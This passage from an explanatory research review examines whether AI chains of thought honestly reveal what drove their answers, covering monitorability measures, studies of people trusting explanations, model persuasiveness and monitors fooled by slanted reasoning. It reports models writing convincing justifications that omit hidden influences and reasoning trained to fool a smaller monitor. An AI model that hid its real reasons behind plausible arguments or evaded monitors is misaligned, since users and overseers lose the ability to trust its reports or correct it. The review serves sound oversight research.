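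The safer conclusion is that on a task like this, models of every size used what they had written, and the larger ones didn't learn to bypass it. That is still reassuring, but the result may not extend to reasoning models. Xin ran the finished Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, openly corrected most of the errors that Kang and colleagues planted in its addition.

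Which questions are hard also depends on the model's size. With only two swaps, the smallest finished Qwen3 model answered correctly without written steps 9% of the time, and the largest did so 58% of the time. A much larger model might not need written steps even for four swaps.

A model can depend on its written steps even when those steps omit what shaped them. According to Xin's own summary of MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, more capable models tended to be harder to monitor, but monitoring worked better when the important factor had shaped the reasoning and not just the final answer.

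### What developers report

OpenAI has begun to publish this kind of measurement regularly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes most leading reasoning models as fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. OpenAI has since included monitorability results in its system cards (published safety reports) for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and released some of the tests for other developers to use. It also says it uses monitors that read chains of thought to flag risky actions and misalignment while training and evaluating GPT-6 Astra.

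Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model grades chains of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly on difficult questions. The researchers say the grades measure how models reason by default and can't replace tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

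Coverage has the same weakness as Yu and colleagues' sufficiency measure: a clear, complete argument for a hinted answer would score highly.

OpenAI's tests come closer to measuring rationalization because some of them plant an influence and check whether the monitor can detect it. But Guan and colleagues explicitly don't require the chain to match the model's internal reasoning, only that a monitor can use it to identify the behaviour. They also combine tests of sycophancy and bias with many others, so a rise in the overall score needn't mean that models acknowledge hints more often. OpenAI's own models tended to score higher than the few outside models in the comparison, but the monitor was also an OpenAI model and may simply be better at reading the style of related models.

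### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

Explanations would protect readers well against rationalization if they helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether they do with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that would be too hard for most participants to solve but close enough to what they had studied that they could follow an explanation. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

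The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25, which saw different explanations:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
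| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones, so the trace helped them judge the answers more accurately. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so gaps of up to about 14 points can easily arise by chance. Seeing both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, which could also be due to chance.

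The participants' ratings are more worrying. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace, which DeepSeek-R1 generated before answering. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided argument after seeing R1's answer.

Feeling that they understood didn't make participants more accurate either. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right in 55.8% of their judgments. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were right in 66.7% of their judgments.

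*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Someone who knows what drove a model's answer should be able to predict what it will say when the question changes slightly. In this small sample, seeing the model's explanations raised people's confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. On some kinds of follow-up question, accuracy didn't improve at all.

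Palod and colleagues also summarize several earlier experiments. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether the answers were right or wrong, while visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones. This is a problem for the acceptance rate, because ordinary users nearly always see one response at a time.

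In Palod's experiment, the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes on exam problems, not answers changed by a hint, so the results are only indirect evidence about rationalization. It also used answers from only one model. To find out whether capability raises the acceptance rate, researchers would have to compare how often the same kinds of readers accept wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger model in one family, with the share of correct answers held equal. Otherwise readers might trust the stronger model only because it was right more often.

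### More convincing without being more correct

If training on human approval rewards persuasive explanations, it could raise the acceptance rate without making answers better. Palod and colleagues suspect that such training is why one-sided explanations are so appealing. Their experiment didn't compare models with and without such training, so it can't confirm this.

Howe and Carroll's experiment shows the effect more directly, although they trained on simulated preferences and the reader was another model, with 8 billion parameters. As training went on, the reader more often approved answers that it didn't approve without seeing the reasoning, although nothing in the training rewarded fooling the reader. The experiment doesn't show whether people would be fooled in the same way, and they may be harder to fool than a model this small.

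### Persuasion on request

Current models can be very persuasive when asked to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or a model that was trying to persuade them. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes.

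The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned more for doing well. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and a model increased them by 21.3 pence.

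The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per message on average, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in each condition predicted how much opinions moved (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). These correlations rest on only 13 conditions, and limiting the model changed its length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the claims as the cause.

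Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuasion on request isn't evidence of rationalization. The researchers assigned each model a position, and it argued for that position because it was told to. The experiment didn't test whether anything had changed the model's own answer or whether the model misreported that influence. A model could argue persuasively when asked and still explain its reasons honestly the rest of the time.

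But the experiment does show what a rationalization could achieve if a model used the same ability to write one. Participants could hardly tell when the persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about equally strongly. Readers who can't spot a false claim are unlikely to notice when a true claim is one-sided.

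### Does ability strengthen bias in models?

For people, the claim that ability strengthens biased reasoning has several parts, and only some of them have been tested in models.

The best-supported finding is that intelligent people show about as much myside bias as everyone else. In models, greater capability seems to reduce some influences and strengthen others. Wan and colleagues measure how strongly a model favours an answer before reasoning, which could match myside bias more closely. However, they tested three models from different families, so their results don't show how the bias changes with size.

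The stronger claim is that better reasoners use their ability selectively, as Kahan's numerate participants seemed to, but this has held up poorly in people. Finding that larger models are more sycophantic isn't enough to show it in models, because a larger model could agree with the user more often without reasoning any better to support the user's view. A test has to show that extra ability helps the model more when it is being pushed towards the correct answer.

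Researchers could run this test with Kahan's tables and a family of models such as Qwen3. Each model would see the gun-ban table with a user who says bans work, one who says they don't, and one who gives no opinion. If larger models are better at finding the correct comparison in all three cases, ability protects against bias. If they improve mainly when the table supports the user's opinion, they are using their ability selectively. None of the experiments described here distinguishes between these two patterns.

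The remaining claim is that able reasoners defend their conclusions more convincingly. Hackenburg and colleagues show that current models can convincingly defend a position they are given. They compared several models with people, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, but they didn't test how convincing models are when a hidden influence has changed their answer. That would require measuring whether readers accept reasoning chains like Young's, which none of these studies showed to people.

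### Stronger readers

If models get better at writing justifications, the models that check them should get better too. Howe and Carroll found that a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was fooled by the trained model's reasoning in no more than two of about 60 cases, regardless of how long the model had been trained. Guan and colleagues found that more time to think helped a weak monitor check a strong model, especially when the monitor could see the model's chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped.

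Developers usually monitor large models with much smaller ones because checking everything with an equally capable model would be slow and expensive. Howe and Carroll's better monitor was judging a small model, so their result doesn't show whether any reader could reliably catch slanted reasoning by the strongest models.

Even a stronger reader may miss a rationalization, because a sound argument that leaves out the hint may contain no trace of it. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collected nine tasks in which the chain of thought omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Leading models with carefully tuned instructions often did no better than chance, and neither did human reviewers. These results show that a more capable reader isn't always enough, but not how common such cases are, since the tasks were chosen because reading was likely to fail.

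Running the question again without the hint would show even a weak monitor that the answer changes. But the reader must first suspect that the hint affected the answer, and has little cause to when a capable model gives good reasons for it.
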